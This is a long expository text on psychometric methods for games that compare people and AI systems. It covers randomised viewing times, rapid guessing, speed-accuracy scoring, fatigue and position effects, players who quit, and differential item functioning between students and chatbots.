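The most reliable way to measure the effect of time is to assign it at random. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned viewing time on a public website run by Northwestern University, where visitors judged whether pictures of people were real or AI-made. The whole study collected 749,828 observations from 50,444 participants, and the results on viewing time come from its main phase, which had 539,749 responses to 599 images.

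After a visitor's first five images, the website randomly limited the viewing time for each further image to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit. Visitors learned the limit before they clicked to reveal the image.

| Viewing time | AI images recognised | Real images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about the same |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about the same |

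Viewing times were assigned at random, so differences in visitors' skill or image difficulty can't explain the rise. With more time, people recognised more AI images without mistaking more photographs for AI, which means their judgement improved and they weren't simply more suspicious. Pooled sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.2 at one second to about 1.65 at 20 seconds.

The gain varied greatly between images. Visitors recognised one AI image 27% of the time after one second and 70% after 20 seconds. The gain also depended on the kind of flaw. Kamali and colleagues distinguish *anatomical* flaws, such as malformed fingers, from *functional* ones, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. At one second, visitors recognised 59% of images with anatomical flaws and 55% of those with functional ones. From one second to unlimited viewing, accuracy improved by 11% for anatomical flaws and 18%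 for functional ones.

If players had only a second, a generator that makes mostly functional mistakes would therefore look more capable than one that makes anatomical mistakes. With more time, its lead would shrink or vanish, so no single capability parameter can describe both situations. A game that compares AIs should at least give players the same time limit for every AI. If it assigns several limits at random, independently of the AI, the analyst can estimate the gap between the AIs at each limit.

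These results come from images the research team picked from more than 3,000 because they were hard to recognise, and the analysis left out those that more than 90% of visitors got right. Accuracy at a glance would probably be higher for ordinary AI images.

### Rapid guesses

A time limit cannot make players try, and in low-stakes games some answer almost immediately to reach the next round or collect a reward.

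Suppose players can tell real images from AI images 80% of the time when they look properly. If a fifth of the answers are random guesses, accuracy drops to 74%, a loss of 0.34 logits. If the guessing starts when version 2 of an image generator arrives, because new players have joined for the prizes, version 2 will appear 0.34 logits more capable than it is.

The measurement researcher Steven Wise and colleagues developed a common way to handle rapid guessing on school and university tests. They set a time threshold for each item, for example a tenth of the average time people spend on it, and classify any faster answer as a rapid guess. A model can then estimate ability from the remaining answers and treat the rapid guesses as chance. The share of a person's answers that take longer than the threshold also measures their effort.

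It can be hard to tell from response time whether a single answer was a guess. Van der Linden reprints the times of two students from data that Wise and two colleagues used. On one question, the first student answered wrong in 3 seconds and the second answered right in 25 seconds. On the next, the first answered right in 4 seconds and the second answered wrong in 16 seconds. The first student was probably guessing on both questions, but the correct answer after 4 seconds, taken alone, could also have come from someone who knew it.

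The threshold therefore needs a check against accuracy. If answers below it are right about as often as chance predicts, they are probably guesses. If they are right much more often, the threshold is too high and removes real successes. Mutak also points to statistical models of guessing and of disengaged answering, which can replace a fixed threshold with a probability that the person was trying.

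Removing fast answers can bias a comparison of AIs. Players can easily spot a glaring error in two seconds. If version 1 makes many glaring errors, a three-second threshold will remove many of the players' successes against it and make it look better than it is. Players may also give up and start guessing because version 2 is hard to beat, in which case their low effort is partly an effect of the AI. An analyst can reduce both problems by judging effort on anchor items that every player sees, and can report the comparison with and without the suspected guesses.

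### A score that fixes the exchange rate

Players trade speed for accuracy in different ways partly because most games never tell them how much a second is worth. Maris and van der Maas (2012), in *Speed-Accuracy Response Models*, start from a scoring rule that does. A correct answer earns the time remaining, and a wrong answer loses it:

score = + time remaining if right, − time remaining if wrong

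Math Garden, a Dutch online game in which children practise arithmetic, adds a point for each second remaining when an answer is correct and subtracts a point for each when it is wrong. It shows the remaining seconds as coins. With a limit of 20 seconds, a correct answer after 5 seconds earns 15 points and a wrong one loses 15. An answer in the last second earns or loses almost nothing.

The rule discourages fast guessing. A player who immediately picks one of four options at random loses 10 points on average. A player who is 60% sure after 5 seconds can expect 3 points from answering then. If seven more seconds would make them 95% sure, waiting raises their expected score to 7.2 points.

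Maris and van der Maas derive a response model from the rule by requiring that a player's total score contain everything the data reveal about ability. The chance of success then follows a 2PL model in which the time limit acts as the discrimination:

log-odds of success = time limit × (θ − b)

A longer time limit separates strong players from weak ones more sharply. Under the same model, fast answers are also the most informative. Quick answers are mostly right for strong players and mostly wrong for weak ones, while answers just before the limit are about equally likely to be right or wrong for both.

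The rule works only if players know it before they start. Applying it afterwards to data from a game that rewarded only accuracy would penalize careful players for following the instructions. Even when everyone knows the rule, some cautious players wait longer than their ability requires, which lowers their scores. And because the score combines speed and accuracy, comparing two AIs on it cannot show whether an AI changed speed or accuracy, but the joint model can, since it has a separate equation for each.

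### Why an AI's seconds are not human seconds

An AI respondent's delay has little in common with human thinking time. Suppose a model writes 3,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before it answers. This takes 30 seconds at 100 tokens a second and a minute on a server half as fast. The reasoning and the answer are the same, but a joint model's estimate of the respondent's speed would change. Some delays are deliberate, like the bots' typing pauses in *Human or Not?*.

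For systems that decide how much to reason, Jo and Wilson suggest modelling the amount of computation instead:

log computation = item's demand + sensitivity × tendency to deliberate + system effects + noise

Computation can mean the number of reasoning tokens, the number of arithmetic operations or the elapsed time. The system effects account for factors such as hardware, server load and settings. The equation resembles the one for human time, but its main respondent parameter is the AI's tendency to deliberate, which describes how much work it does, rather than how quickly it gets through a given amount of work. That tendency depends on the system's design, the prompt and the operator's budget.

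Token counts don't depend on server speed, but they are still hard to compare between AIs, since a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. They are more useful within one AI, where an evaluator can assign reasoning budgets at random, as Kamali and colleagues did with viewing times, and measure how accuracy rises with the budget.

People and AIs can therefore share a scale for accuracy without sharing one for time. Balepur and colleagues also timed an AI agent that followed the same plans as their players, but they fitted its results separately, so they didn't have to treat human and AI times as comparable. Time horizons also avoid this comparison, because they measure an AI's ability by how long tasks take people and ignore how long the AI takes.

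The AI's delay still matters when a person has to wait for it. On the hardware that Yadav and colleagues describe, their model could handle about 0.3 requests per second, or one every 3.3 seconds. If several players share a chip and the 120-second clock keeps running while they wait, they have less time to think when the game is busy. A game should record waiting time and the player's thinking time separately. Waiting time depends on the servers, and an analyst comparing two versions of an AI can adjust for it unless the comparison is meant to include it.

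## Fatigue, practice and players who quit

Games record whether a player succeeded on each item and where that item came in the session, but not how tired the player was. From many such records, an analyst can estimate a *position effect*, the change in success that comes from an item's place in the session. The effect combines several influences, because players tire, learn, and lose or gain interest as they play.

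Suppose that by the tenth photograph, practice has raised a player's log-odds by 0.5, while tiredness has lowered them by 0.3 and boredom by 0.2. The position effect is then zero, although the player is more skilled and more tired than at the start.

Performance can fall or rise during a test. Nagy et al. (2018) describe a gradual decline in correct answers towards the end of a test as well documented, and say its size varies between people, subjects and schools. Hodas et al. (2018), in *Model of Cognitive Dynamics Predicts Performance on Standardized Tests*, found that accuracy on online practice questions fell during a session and recovered after long breaks. But in *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, university students who spent about two hours on each exam showed no such decline. They did equally well on the first and second 50 questions of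 two exams, and their scores rose from 74% to 79% on another. Those students may have tried harder than people playing a free game, or the later questions may have been easier.

Breaks help tell the causes apart, because rest should restore a tired player without erasing what the player has learned. But a player who does better after a break may instead have regained interest.

### Adding position to the model

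The simplest model gives every player the same change per item, δ:

log-odds of success = θ − b + δ × (position − 1)

If δ is −0.05, a player with a 60% chance on the first of ten items would have a 49% chance on an equally difficult tenth item.

People differ in how quickly they tire or learn. Debeer and Janssen (2013), in *Modeling Item‐Position Effects Within an IRT Framework*, set out models that allow for this and applied them to a French listening test and to the 2006 round of PISA, an international school survey. A basic version adds a personal deviation d to the slope:

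log-odds of success = θ − b + (δ + d) × (position − 1)

Ability θ now means ability at the start of the session. If two players start equal but one has a total slope of 0 and the other −0.1, they will be 0.9 logits apart by the tenth item. Which player is better, and by how much, therefore depends on when in the session the analyst compares them.

Trendtel and Robitzsch (2021), in *A Bayesian item response model for examining item position effects*, call this second personal trait *persistence* and also allow the effect to follow a curve. Kanopka and Domingue (2025), in *A Position-Sensitive Mixture Item Response Model*, combine two response functions and warn that ignoring position complicates comparisons even between people who took the same test. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) documents position effects in the ENEM, Brazil's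 national university entrance exam. The testing agency grades the exam with a 3PL model that has no position term, which suggests that its ability estimates are biased.

Short game sessions contain little information about any one player's slope. If a player answers ten items with a 50% chance of getting each right, the standard error of their slope is about 0.22 logits per item, or 2 logits between the first item and the tenth. With 1,000 such players, the standard error of the average slope is about 0.007 logits per item. Short sessions can therefore show how the average player changes, but can rarely identify which players tire quickly.

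### The fatigue curve in the photograph game

In the equation that Yadav and colleagues proposed for their photograph game, fatigue lowers the log-odds by γF, where j is the photograph's position among the N in the session:

F = 1 − e^(−λ(j − 1)/N)

How close F gets to 1 within ten photographs depends on the fatigue rate λ:

| Photograph | F with λ = 0.1 | F with λ = 1 | F with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
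| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

With λ at 1, fatigue reaches only 0.59 by the last of ten photographs. Because the formula divides by N, fatigue would be only 0.63 at the end of a session of 100. A player on the tenth photograph of that longer session would have a fatigue of just 0.09, despite having seen as many photographs as a player finishing the session of ten. A fatigue rate estimated in short sessions therefore cannot be applied unchanged to longer ones.

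The curve is also steepest at the start. With λ at 1, players lose more than twice as much between the first and second photographs as between the ninth and tenth. A player who tires only after a quarter of an hour would show the opposite pattern.

When λ is small, the curve is almost a straight line and the penalty γF is close to γλ(j − 1)/N, so the data determine only the product γλ. For example, γ = 10 with λ = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.86 logits on the tenth photograph, and γ = 20 with λ = 0.05 gives 0.88. F is about twice as high in the first fit, but no realistic amount of game data would distinguish the two. An analyst can report the penalty in logits but should not interpret F as a level of tiredness.

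Both γ and λ must be positive, so the curve cannot represent improvement. If practice outweighed tiredness, the fitted penalty would shrink to zero. Practised players who ask their questions faster would get a larger time bonus, and the planned ability updates would count the rest of the gain from practice as skill. The developers write fatigue as belonging to a particular player, but the formula has no player-specific terms, so the curve is the same for everyone.

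Finally, the symbol j identifies the photograph in the difficulty term but gives the photograph's place in the session in the fatigue term. These are the same only if every player sees the photographs in the same order, and in that case the data cannot separate fatigue from difficulty.

### Two photographs in two orders

Suppose everyone sees photograph X and then photograph Y, and success falls by 0.7 logits. Y may be 0.7 logits harder, or the photographs may be equally hard and players may do worse on Y because they are tired. Any combination of these explanations that adds up to 0.7 fits the data equally well, however many people play.

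Showing the photographs in the opposite order to half the players, chosen at random, solves the problem:

| Players | First photograph | Second photograph | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | X: 62% | Y: 45% | −0.7 |
| Group B | Y: 52% | X: 55% | +0.1 |

Position affects both groups' changes equally, but the difference in difficulty between X and Y moves them by equal amounts in opposite directions. The position effect is therefore the average of −0.7 and +0.1, which is −0.3 logits. Group A's change is 0.4 logits below that average and group B's is 0.4 above it, so Y is 0.4 logits harder than X.

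This calculation assumes that position affects both photographs equally and that players learn nothing from one that helps them with the other. If players learned a trick from X that works on Y, but learned nothing from Y that helps with X, the estimates would mix the effect of that trick with the effects of difficulty and fatigue.

*Multilevel Modeling of Item Position Effects* applies the same principle to a pilot of the GRE, a graduate school admission test, in which the same items appeared in different positions. The photograph game may already have varied positions enough, because choosing its simple pictures at random would have put each one in many positions. The equation would then need only separate symbols for the photograph and its position.

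### When position distorts a comparison of AIs

Suppose players' log-odds of catching an error fall by 0.05 with each photograph. If version 1 of an AI always answers questions about photographs 1–5 and version 2 about photographs 6–10, players see version 2's answers an average of five photographs later. Its errors will seem 0.25 logits harder to find, even if the two versions are identical.

If the game mixes the versions at random, fatigue lowers players' log-odds by about 0.23 on average for both versions, so the gap between them is unaffected. The lower level still matters to a company that compares its catch rate with one from a game with shorter sessions. It also matters when people and AIs answer the same items. An AI that starts afresh on every question cannot tire, so a longer session can change its position relative to the human players even if the AI hasn't changed.

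Mixing does not fully solve the problem if tiredness affects the versions differently. Tired players may still notice glaring errors but miss subtle ones. The gap between an AI with glaring errors and one with subtle errors would then grow during the session, so the average gap would depend on the session's length. An analyst can check for this by estimating the gap separately for early and late items.

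Time of day can have a similar effect, though probably a much smaller one. In Danish public schools, the timetable and the availability of computers determine when pupils take national tests. *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests* (Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan, 2016) used four school years of results, about 2 million tests according to HealthDay's *Standardized test scores decline with each passing hour of school*. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day (95% interval 0.7 to 1.0%). A break of 20 to 30 minutes raised them by 1.7% of a standard deviation (1.2 to 2.2%), which offsets nearly two hours of decline. Journals have retracted other papers by Gino over doubts about their data. The website Many Co-Authors, which records who collected the data for Gino's papers, lists this study.

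If a similar decline applied to a game whose players' skills have a standard deviation of 1 logit, meeting a version four hours later would shift the comparison by only about 0.04 logits. Differences between the people who play at each hour could easily have a larger effect. The pupils did not choose when to take their tests, but players choose when to play, and those who play at midnight may differ in many ways from those who play at noon.

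### How quickly players learn

In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) recorded 709 games by 32 master's and doctoral students who reported no recent experience with the game they played. Twelve students played Four in a Row, eleven played Othello on a small board, and nine played CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat. Each student completed at least 11 games.

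The researchers evaluated individual moves as well as final results. For each position, they identified a *greedy* move that looks immediately attractive, such as the Othello move that flips the most discs. They then checked whether the student chose a better move, based on a solver, a limited search or a score for how well the cat was contained. The median student improved on this within the first two groups of five games.

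More specific measures, comparing each student's first three games with the last three, showed the same trend:

| Game | What improved | Students who improved |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | Choosing the solver's best column | 12 of 12 |
| Four in a Row | Choosing well when one move was much better | 11 of 12 |
| Othello | Choosing well when one move was much better | 10 of 11 |
| Othello | Keeping more moves available than the opponent | 7 of 11 |
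| CircleCat | Lengthening the cat's escape route | 9 of 9 |
| CircleCat | Shrinking the area the cat could reach | 8 of 9 |

Seven improvements out of eleven could easily be luck, since eleven coin flips give seven or more heads 27% of the time. The other results are much harder to attribute to chance. However, the sample is small, and Guo and colleagues note that some students became distracted or learned something other than the intended strategy.

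This learning barely showed in players' win rates. *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026), a Japanese digest of the study, reports that the median win rate rose from 0% in the first ten games to 10% in the last ten in Four in a Row, but stayed at 0% in Othello and at 20% in CircleCat. When players lose nearly every game, even a clear gain in skill produces few extra wins, so a position effect estimated from wins alone could be close to zero while players' moves were improving.

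AI players can also change with experience. Guo and colleagues had four kinds of language-model agent, all designed to learn from earlier games, play 128 games each. The agents' moves sometimes improved for a while, but the gains were noisy and often disappeared. So an analyst should not assume that such an agent's ability is fixed, even if the underlying language model never changes.

### When players leave

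Players who quit leave no later results, so the last items in a session come from a different group of people than the first. Suppose half the players succeed 80% of the time and the other half 40%, and nobody learns or tires. Everyone tries one item, and then some leave:

| Who leaves | Success on item 1 | Success on item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone who failed | 60% | 67% |
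| Everyone who succeeded | 60% | 50% |

The remaining group is stronger and seems to have learned when players leave after failing, but is weaker and seems tired when they leave after succeeding.

Agarwal, Burghardt and Lerman (2017), in *On Quitting*, studied quitting in Axon, an online game in which players grow a nerve fibre and score by its length. Their data from spring 2012 covered over 3 million games by more than 850,000 players. They counted a new session after any pause of at least two hours and divided players into four groups by their scores in their first three games.

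Scores rose during sessions in all four groups. Players were more likely to stop after a big improvement, especially a jump of 10,000 to 15,000 points, whereas after a worse score, the size of the drop made little difference to how many quit. The last game of a session therefore had an unusually high score, so comparing each player's first and last games would overestimate how much players learned.

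This bias can be large. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of winning each game and stops after their first win. Averaging the players' individual success rates gives 69%, because half the players win their first game and stop with a 100% success rate. Pooling all the games gives the correct 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues use the same bias to question an earlier finding about rest. In a 2014 study of the same data, Tom Stafford and Michael Dewar found that players who spread their first ten games over more than a day scored higher. Those players must have played at least two sessions, so their ten games were likely to include more of the high scores that end a session. When Agarwal's team left out the last game, scores still rose somewhat between sessions, but the team could not tell whether rest helped people learn or only let them recover from exhaustion.

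To check that the rise within sessions was real, the researchers shuffled the games in each session, and the upward trend disappeared. This confirms that the order of the games mattered, but it does not prove that practice caused the rise. The researchers acknowledge that a game that gradually became easier would give the same result.

They also found that players who kept going after a worse score were more successful later. But they measured success by the median of a player's three best later scores, and people who play more games have more chances at high scores, so part of the link may come from the measure itself.

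A model that includes player skill and uses every recorded result can largely correct for players who quit because of their results, since those results are in the data. It cannot correct for players who quit for reasons the game does not record. For example, if tired players leave and fresh ones stay, the model will underestimate the effect of fatigue.

Quitting can distort a comparison even when the game assigns versions of an AI at random, because random assignment only balances the players who start. If version 2's errors are so subtle that weaker players give up, the remaining players will be stronger, and the errors will look easier to catch than they are. A company should therefore report how many players quit each version and compare the versions on the first few items, before many have left.

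In the photograph game, most people who started a session went through all ten photographs, so quitting within a session was probably a minor problem. But so few players returned that a comparison between weeks would involve largely different people.

### An extra round without the AI

The order of tasks can also distort an estimate of how much an AI helps. In the main data of *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people always answered questions alone before they answered different questions with an AI. Some of their improvement could therefore come from practice, and tiredness could hide part of the AI's help.

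Riedl and Weidmann checked this with a randomly chosen group of participants who had answered two rounds alone before they got the AI. Including them added 3,056 answers and let the model distinguish three phases: alone, alone again, and with the AI.

An invented example shows how the extra group separates the two effects. All figures are average log-odds of a correct answer on equally difficult questions:

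| Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the second round | Alone: 0.2 | With the AI: 1.3 |
| Alone in both rounds | Alone: 0.2 | Alone: 0.1 |

The first group did 1.1 logits better in the second round, with AI help, than in the first. But people who worked alone in both rounds got worse by 0.1 logits, so without help the first group would probably have fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. The boost from the AI is therefore 1.2 logits, the difference between the groups in the second round.

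The real data showed the same pattern. People did slightly worse in their second round alone, which Riedl and Weidmann interpret as fatigue. They conclude that their main analysis slightly underestimated the benefit of the AI. The drop came after only three questions, so waning interest is at least as plausible as tiredness. The correction works either way, as long as people working with the AI would have changed by the same amount.

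The repeated round also gives a hint of how much people differ in their response to order. Ability in the two solo rounds correlated at 0.82, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.98. If ability was equally spread out in both rounds, that correlation implies that the standard deviation of individual changes was about 0.6 times that of ability. The interval is wide enough to allow for much smaller or larger differences.

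### Designing for change

The most useful precaution is to randomise the order of items and AI versions for each player. In short sessions, chance can leave a noticeable imbalance, so it is better to have each version appear equally often in each position. Both methods protect the comparison even if the analyst does not know whether players are tiring or learning.

Short sessions limit fatigue and quitting, but they yield fewer answers per player. The photograph game's sessions took at most 20 minutes. A company can also offer a break halfway through, as long as the versions are balanced both before and after it.

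Anchor items near the beginning and end of a session measure the position effect directly. Players may remember an exact repeat, so it is better to draw two different anchors from the same pool and randomize their order. If 1,000 players each answer one early and one late, with a success rate around 50%, the estimated position effect has a standard error of about 0.09 logits.

For players who return over weeks, the model can let ability change over time. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) does this for students and adds separate effects for the day and the test, so one bad evening need not count as a lasting loss of skill. Yadav and colleagues' proposed update for player ability has no day effect, so any tiredness their fatigue curve missed would also lower a player's score for the next session.

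If a model lets players' ability change over time and a company replaces version 1 of an AI with version 2 overnight, a drop in players' success the next day could mean that version 2 is stronger or that all the players had a bad day. Keeping both versions in use for a while separates the two explanations, because a bad day would affect players facing either version.

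## What must hold for the estimate to be valid

Randomising the order of items and versions guards against fatigue and practice effects, but a capability estimate also depends on assumptions that randomisation cannot guarantee. If one of these assumptions fails, more data will not correct the estimate.

### How many abilities there are

An ordinary item response model estimates a single ability for each respondent. Players who hunt for an AI's errors may need at least two abilities, such as noticing small details and recognising which questions are hard for an AI. A single score summarises both well if they are strongly correlated across players. Otherwise the score is an average that depends on the mix of items, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low.

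Language models that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examined MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. Models' ability in science and technology subjects correlated at 0.965 with their ability in the other subjects. Even so, a statistical model that treated these as two separate abilities predicted withheld answers better than one that assumed a single ability.

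Even with a correlation of 0.965 between two abilities, models that are close overall can rank differently on each. If each ability has a standard deviation of 1 among the models, the gap between a model's two abilities has a standard deviation of about 0.26. Two models that are 0.1 apart overall could easily swap places on a test with more science. The correlation also depends on how varied the models are. If the standard deviation of their general ability were a quarter as large, the same differences between subjects would lower the correlation to about 0.63.

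An analyst can check the number of abilities by subtracting the model's predictions from the answers and looking for patterns in what remains. Song and Hong (2026) did this in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* for a digital skills questionnaire that 6,245 Korean adults answered. The strongest remaining pattern scored about 1.6, compared with 1.20–1.24 in answers simulated from the fitted model. It separated tasks such as setting up a device from scanning for malware and writing documents.

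The usual fix is to estimate several abilities, but short game sessions rarely contain enough answers for that. Jo and Wilson describe another option, the *cognitive diagnostic model*, which replaces the ability with a list of skills that a respondent either has or lacks. In one version, an item requires all of its listed skills. This suits a question about the total on a photographed receipt, because an AI that cannot read the digits cannot make up for it by being good at addition. In another version, any one of the listed skills is enough.

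### Answers that depend on each other

The estimate assumes local independence, which means that outcomes are independent once skill and difficulty are fixed. Asking several questions about one photograph breaks this assumption, because a player who has noticed a half-hidden clock while answering one question can use it to answer another.

Treating correlated results as independent mainly makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose a player asks five questions about each of ten photographs, and results on the same photograph correlate at 0.3. The 50 answers carry as much information as about 23 independent ones, and the true standard error is about one and a half times the model's estimate.

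Players who share tricks can also shift the estimate. If someone posts a type of question that always defeats version 1, its estimated capability will fall as the post spreads. Version 2 may have an equally bad weakness that nobody has found yet. The comparison then partly measures how long each version has been in use.

A common test, called Q3, subtracts the model's predictions from the answers to two items and correlates what remains. Song and Hong treated correlations above 0.20 as a warning of dependence between items. After adjusting for the average correlation, they found two pairs slightly above that limit, each consisting of two similar set-up tasks. Dropping one item from each pair left the main comparisons unchanged. This check is useful when some dependence is unavoidable.

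If an analyst does not count each photograph as a single result, a random effect for every combination of player and photograph can absorb the dependence among a player's answers about the same photograph. The analyst can also treat all of a player's answers as one cluster when calculating standard errors. Takayama and Shimizu warn that clustering does not help with dependence between clusters, which shared tricks create. Showing new photographs and comparing both versions over the same week helps more.

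Asking the same AI a question 20 times can reduce the noise in its result, but the AI is still only one respondent. AIs from one company may share weaknesses, so ten related models provide less information about items than ten unrelated ones.

### Items that are harder for an AI than for people

Measurement invariance requires an item to have the same difficulty for every group of respondents. Suppose a game has two kinds of item, X and Y, both with difficulty 0 for people. An AI succeeds on 95% of X items and 5% of Y items. On a test with equal numbers of each, it gets half right, like the average person. The table shows the AI's Rasch ability on other 20-item tests, with people's ability having a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

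| Items in the test | AI's success rate | AI's estimated ability | AI's percentile among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 X | 95% | 2.94 | Above 99 |
| 15 X, 5 Y | 72.5% | 0.97 | 83 |
| 10 X, 10 Y | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 5 X, 15 Y | 27.5% | −0.97 | 17 |
| 20 Y | 5% | −2.94 | Below 1 |

The human results give no warning, because the average person gets 50% on every one of these tests.

The analyst cannot tell from the answers which row is right, either. The AI may be an excellent player with an unusual weakness on Y, or a poor one with an unusual strength on X. If the analyst uses X items as anchors, assuming they work the same way for people and AIs, the AI's estimated ability is 2.94 and Y items are 5.9 logits harder for it than for people. If the analyst uses Y items as anchors instead, the estimate is −2.94.

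Real tests contain similar pairs. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave a school chemistry test to six chatbots, three from an older generation and three from a newer one. Questions 13 and 14 were about equally hard for the 931 students, who got them right 82.0% and 82.7% of the time. The chatbots got them right 97.9% and 45.8% of the time. An estimate based only on question 13 would place the chatbots about 2.3 logits above the students, while one based only on question 14 would place them about 1.7 logits below.

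### Testing for differences between groups

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when respondents of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of success on it. The tutorial *Checking Equity* demonstrates that two groups can differ in their total scores even when no item is biased, so a test for DIF has to compare respondents who did equally well on the rest of the items.

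Zeinfeld and colleagues used a logistic regression for each item:

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × score on the other items + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

Group is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ differs from 0 and β₃ does not, the item favours one group by the same amount at every level of ability. If β₃ differs from 0, the size or direction of the advantage changes with ability. The researchers flagged an item only if the difference was statistically significant and including it in the model improved the fit by a set amount.

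The regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 items on a university entrance exam. To measure false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of people, 50 times for each test. The regression then flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry items in more than 10% of the runs, including one of the original ten. Success on each of these three items hardly correlated with success on the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend excluding such items beforehand.

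Two chemistry experts examined the flagged items. The chatbots did better than equally able students on items where a wrong option matched a common misconception, for example that table salt consists of atoms. Students did better on items with diagrams that left out the water molecules, subtle wording or long calculations.

The chatbot records came from repeated runs of only six models, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent records would be. A success rate of 46% could mean that three models nearly always solved the question and three nearly always failed. The researchers also note that the newer models may have seen the questions in training, and that a question may be flagged because the test draws on several abilities. Still, the largest gaps are too big to dismiss as noise.

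Groups of players can differ in the same way. Small details are harder to see on a phone, so if version 2 of an AI is released with a phone app, players will miss more of its errors and version 2 will look stronger than it is. Translation can also change items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. On average, 48.3% of items in a set of maths problems showed DIF, and difficulties shifted by 1.14 logits in either direction. On MMLU, the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 logits. The old difficulties may therefore no longer apply when a game opens in a new country.

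Flagged items can have a separate difficulty for each group, as suggested for AdvScore, while the remaining items serve as anchors. Deleting flagged items is riskier. In the example above, deleting Y would raise the AI's estimated ability from average to outstanding, although Y may be half the job.

### Infit: answers that are too predictable

Another check measures how far the answers to an item scatter around the model's predictions. For right-or-wrong answers, the statistic called *infit* is:

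infit = sum of (result − P)² / sum of P(1 − P)

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, P is the predicted chance of success, and the sums run over all respondents. The expected value is 1. Suppose the model predicts that 100 strong players will succeed 80% of the time and 100 weak players 20% of the time:

| Strong players who succeed | Weak players who succeed | Infit |
|---|---|---|
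| 80 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.75 |

Infit is low when answers are more predictable than the model implies and high when they are more erratic. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) cites 0.7 to 1.3 as a reasonable range for low-stakes multiple-choice tests and 0.8 to 1.2 for high-stakes ones. It also notes that a low value can indicate dependent items.

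Song and Hong used infit to compare people with an AI. Their questionnaire had 14 items asking whether a person could do tasks such as scanning for malware without help, answered on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered in the role of 1,300 invented Koreans, whose age, education, region and sex matched the population. They fixed the item difficulties at the values estimated from people. The AI's infit was between 0.45 and 0.68 for 12 of the 14 items, while people's infit ranged from 0.80 to 1.27 across all 14.

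The other two items, both about malware, had AI infit values of 1.46 and 1.78. Relative to the other tasks, malware scanning was 1.8 logits harder for the AI than for people. When the researchers let item difficulties differ between the AI and people, the infit values fell to 0.73 and 1.08, so most of the misfit came from DIF.

Two familiar checks would not have revealed the problem. *Internal consistency*, a measure of how well answers to different items agree, was about as high for the AI as for people. The low infit also disappeared when the researchers estimated the item difficulties from the AI's answers alone, because the model accounted for the extra predictability by spreading the difficulties further apart. Anyone placing an AI on a human scale therefore has to check the fit on that scale.

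These were statements about invented people's skills, and the AI did not perform any of the tasks. The study is good evidence that this model's answers vary less than people's, but it does not show that AIs' results would also vary less on a test of ability.

### Can one ability describe people and AIs?

Supporters of a shared scale can point out that an ability estimate only has to predict results. A chess rating works without anyone knowing whether a player calculates deeply or relies on memory. Gor and colleagues took this approach when they placed quiz players and AI systems on common scales, though they needed five skills to do it.

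Language models' answers have had mixed success in predicting the properties of test items for people. Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, compared people with 240 language models on a test of linguistic reasoning. The models' answers predicted the items' properties for people consistently well in some categories of language and consistently poorly in others. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, 18 models agreed with people best on reading comprehension, but the correlations were not very strong overall.

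Models may rank items in roughly the human order and still misjudge how hard they are. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* reports a typical error of 1.90 in one case where the difficulties ran from −2 to 2. If those difficulties were spread evenly, rating every item as average in difficulty would have given an error of only about 1.15.

The chemistry test is harder to reconcile with the idea that students and chatbots rely on the same underlying ability. Zeinfeld and colleagues list success rates for both groups on its 22 questions, and the two sets of rates have a correlation of about −0.07. Knowing which questions students found hard would not have helped predict which ones the chatbots would fail. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* describes a similar mismatch on the US medical licensing exam,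 where most models easily solved the questions that people failed most often.

Critics attribute such results to differences in how people and AIs arrive at answers. Jo and Wilson argue that human mistakes are reasonably close to random, whereas an AI's success can change systematically with its settings, the wording of a question or the preceding conversation. *Applying IRT to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) uses such differences to detect cheating, by looking for answer patterns that do not fit a human test-taker.

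*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) draws the strictest conclusion, that comparing scores between people and AIs is invalid without measurement invariance. Its example is a personality test. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, also found that two personality questionnaires did not measure similar traits in people and in three language models. Evidence from personality tests is weaker evidence about capability, because personality items, unlike maths problems, don't have the same right answer for every test-taker.

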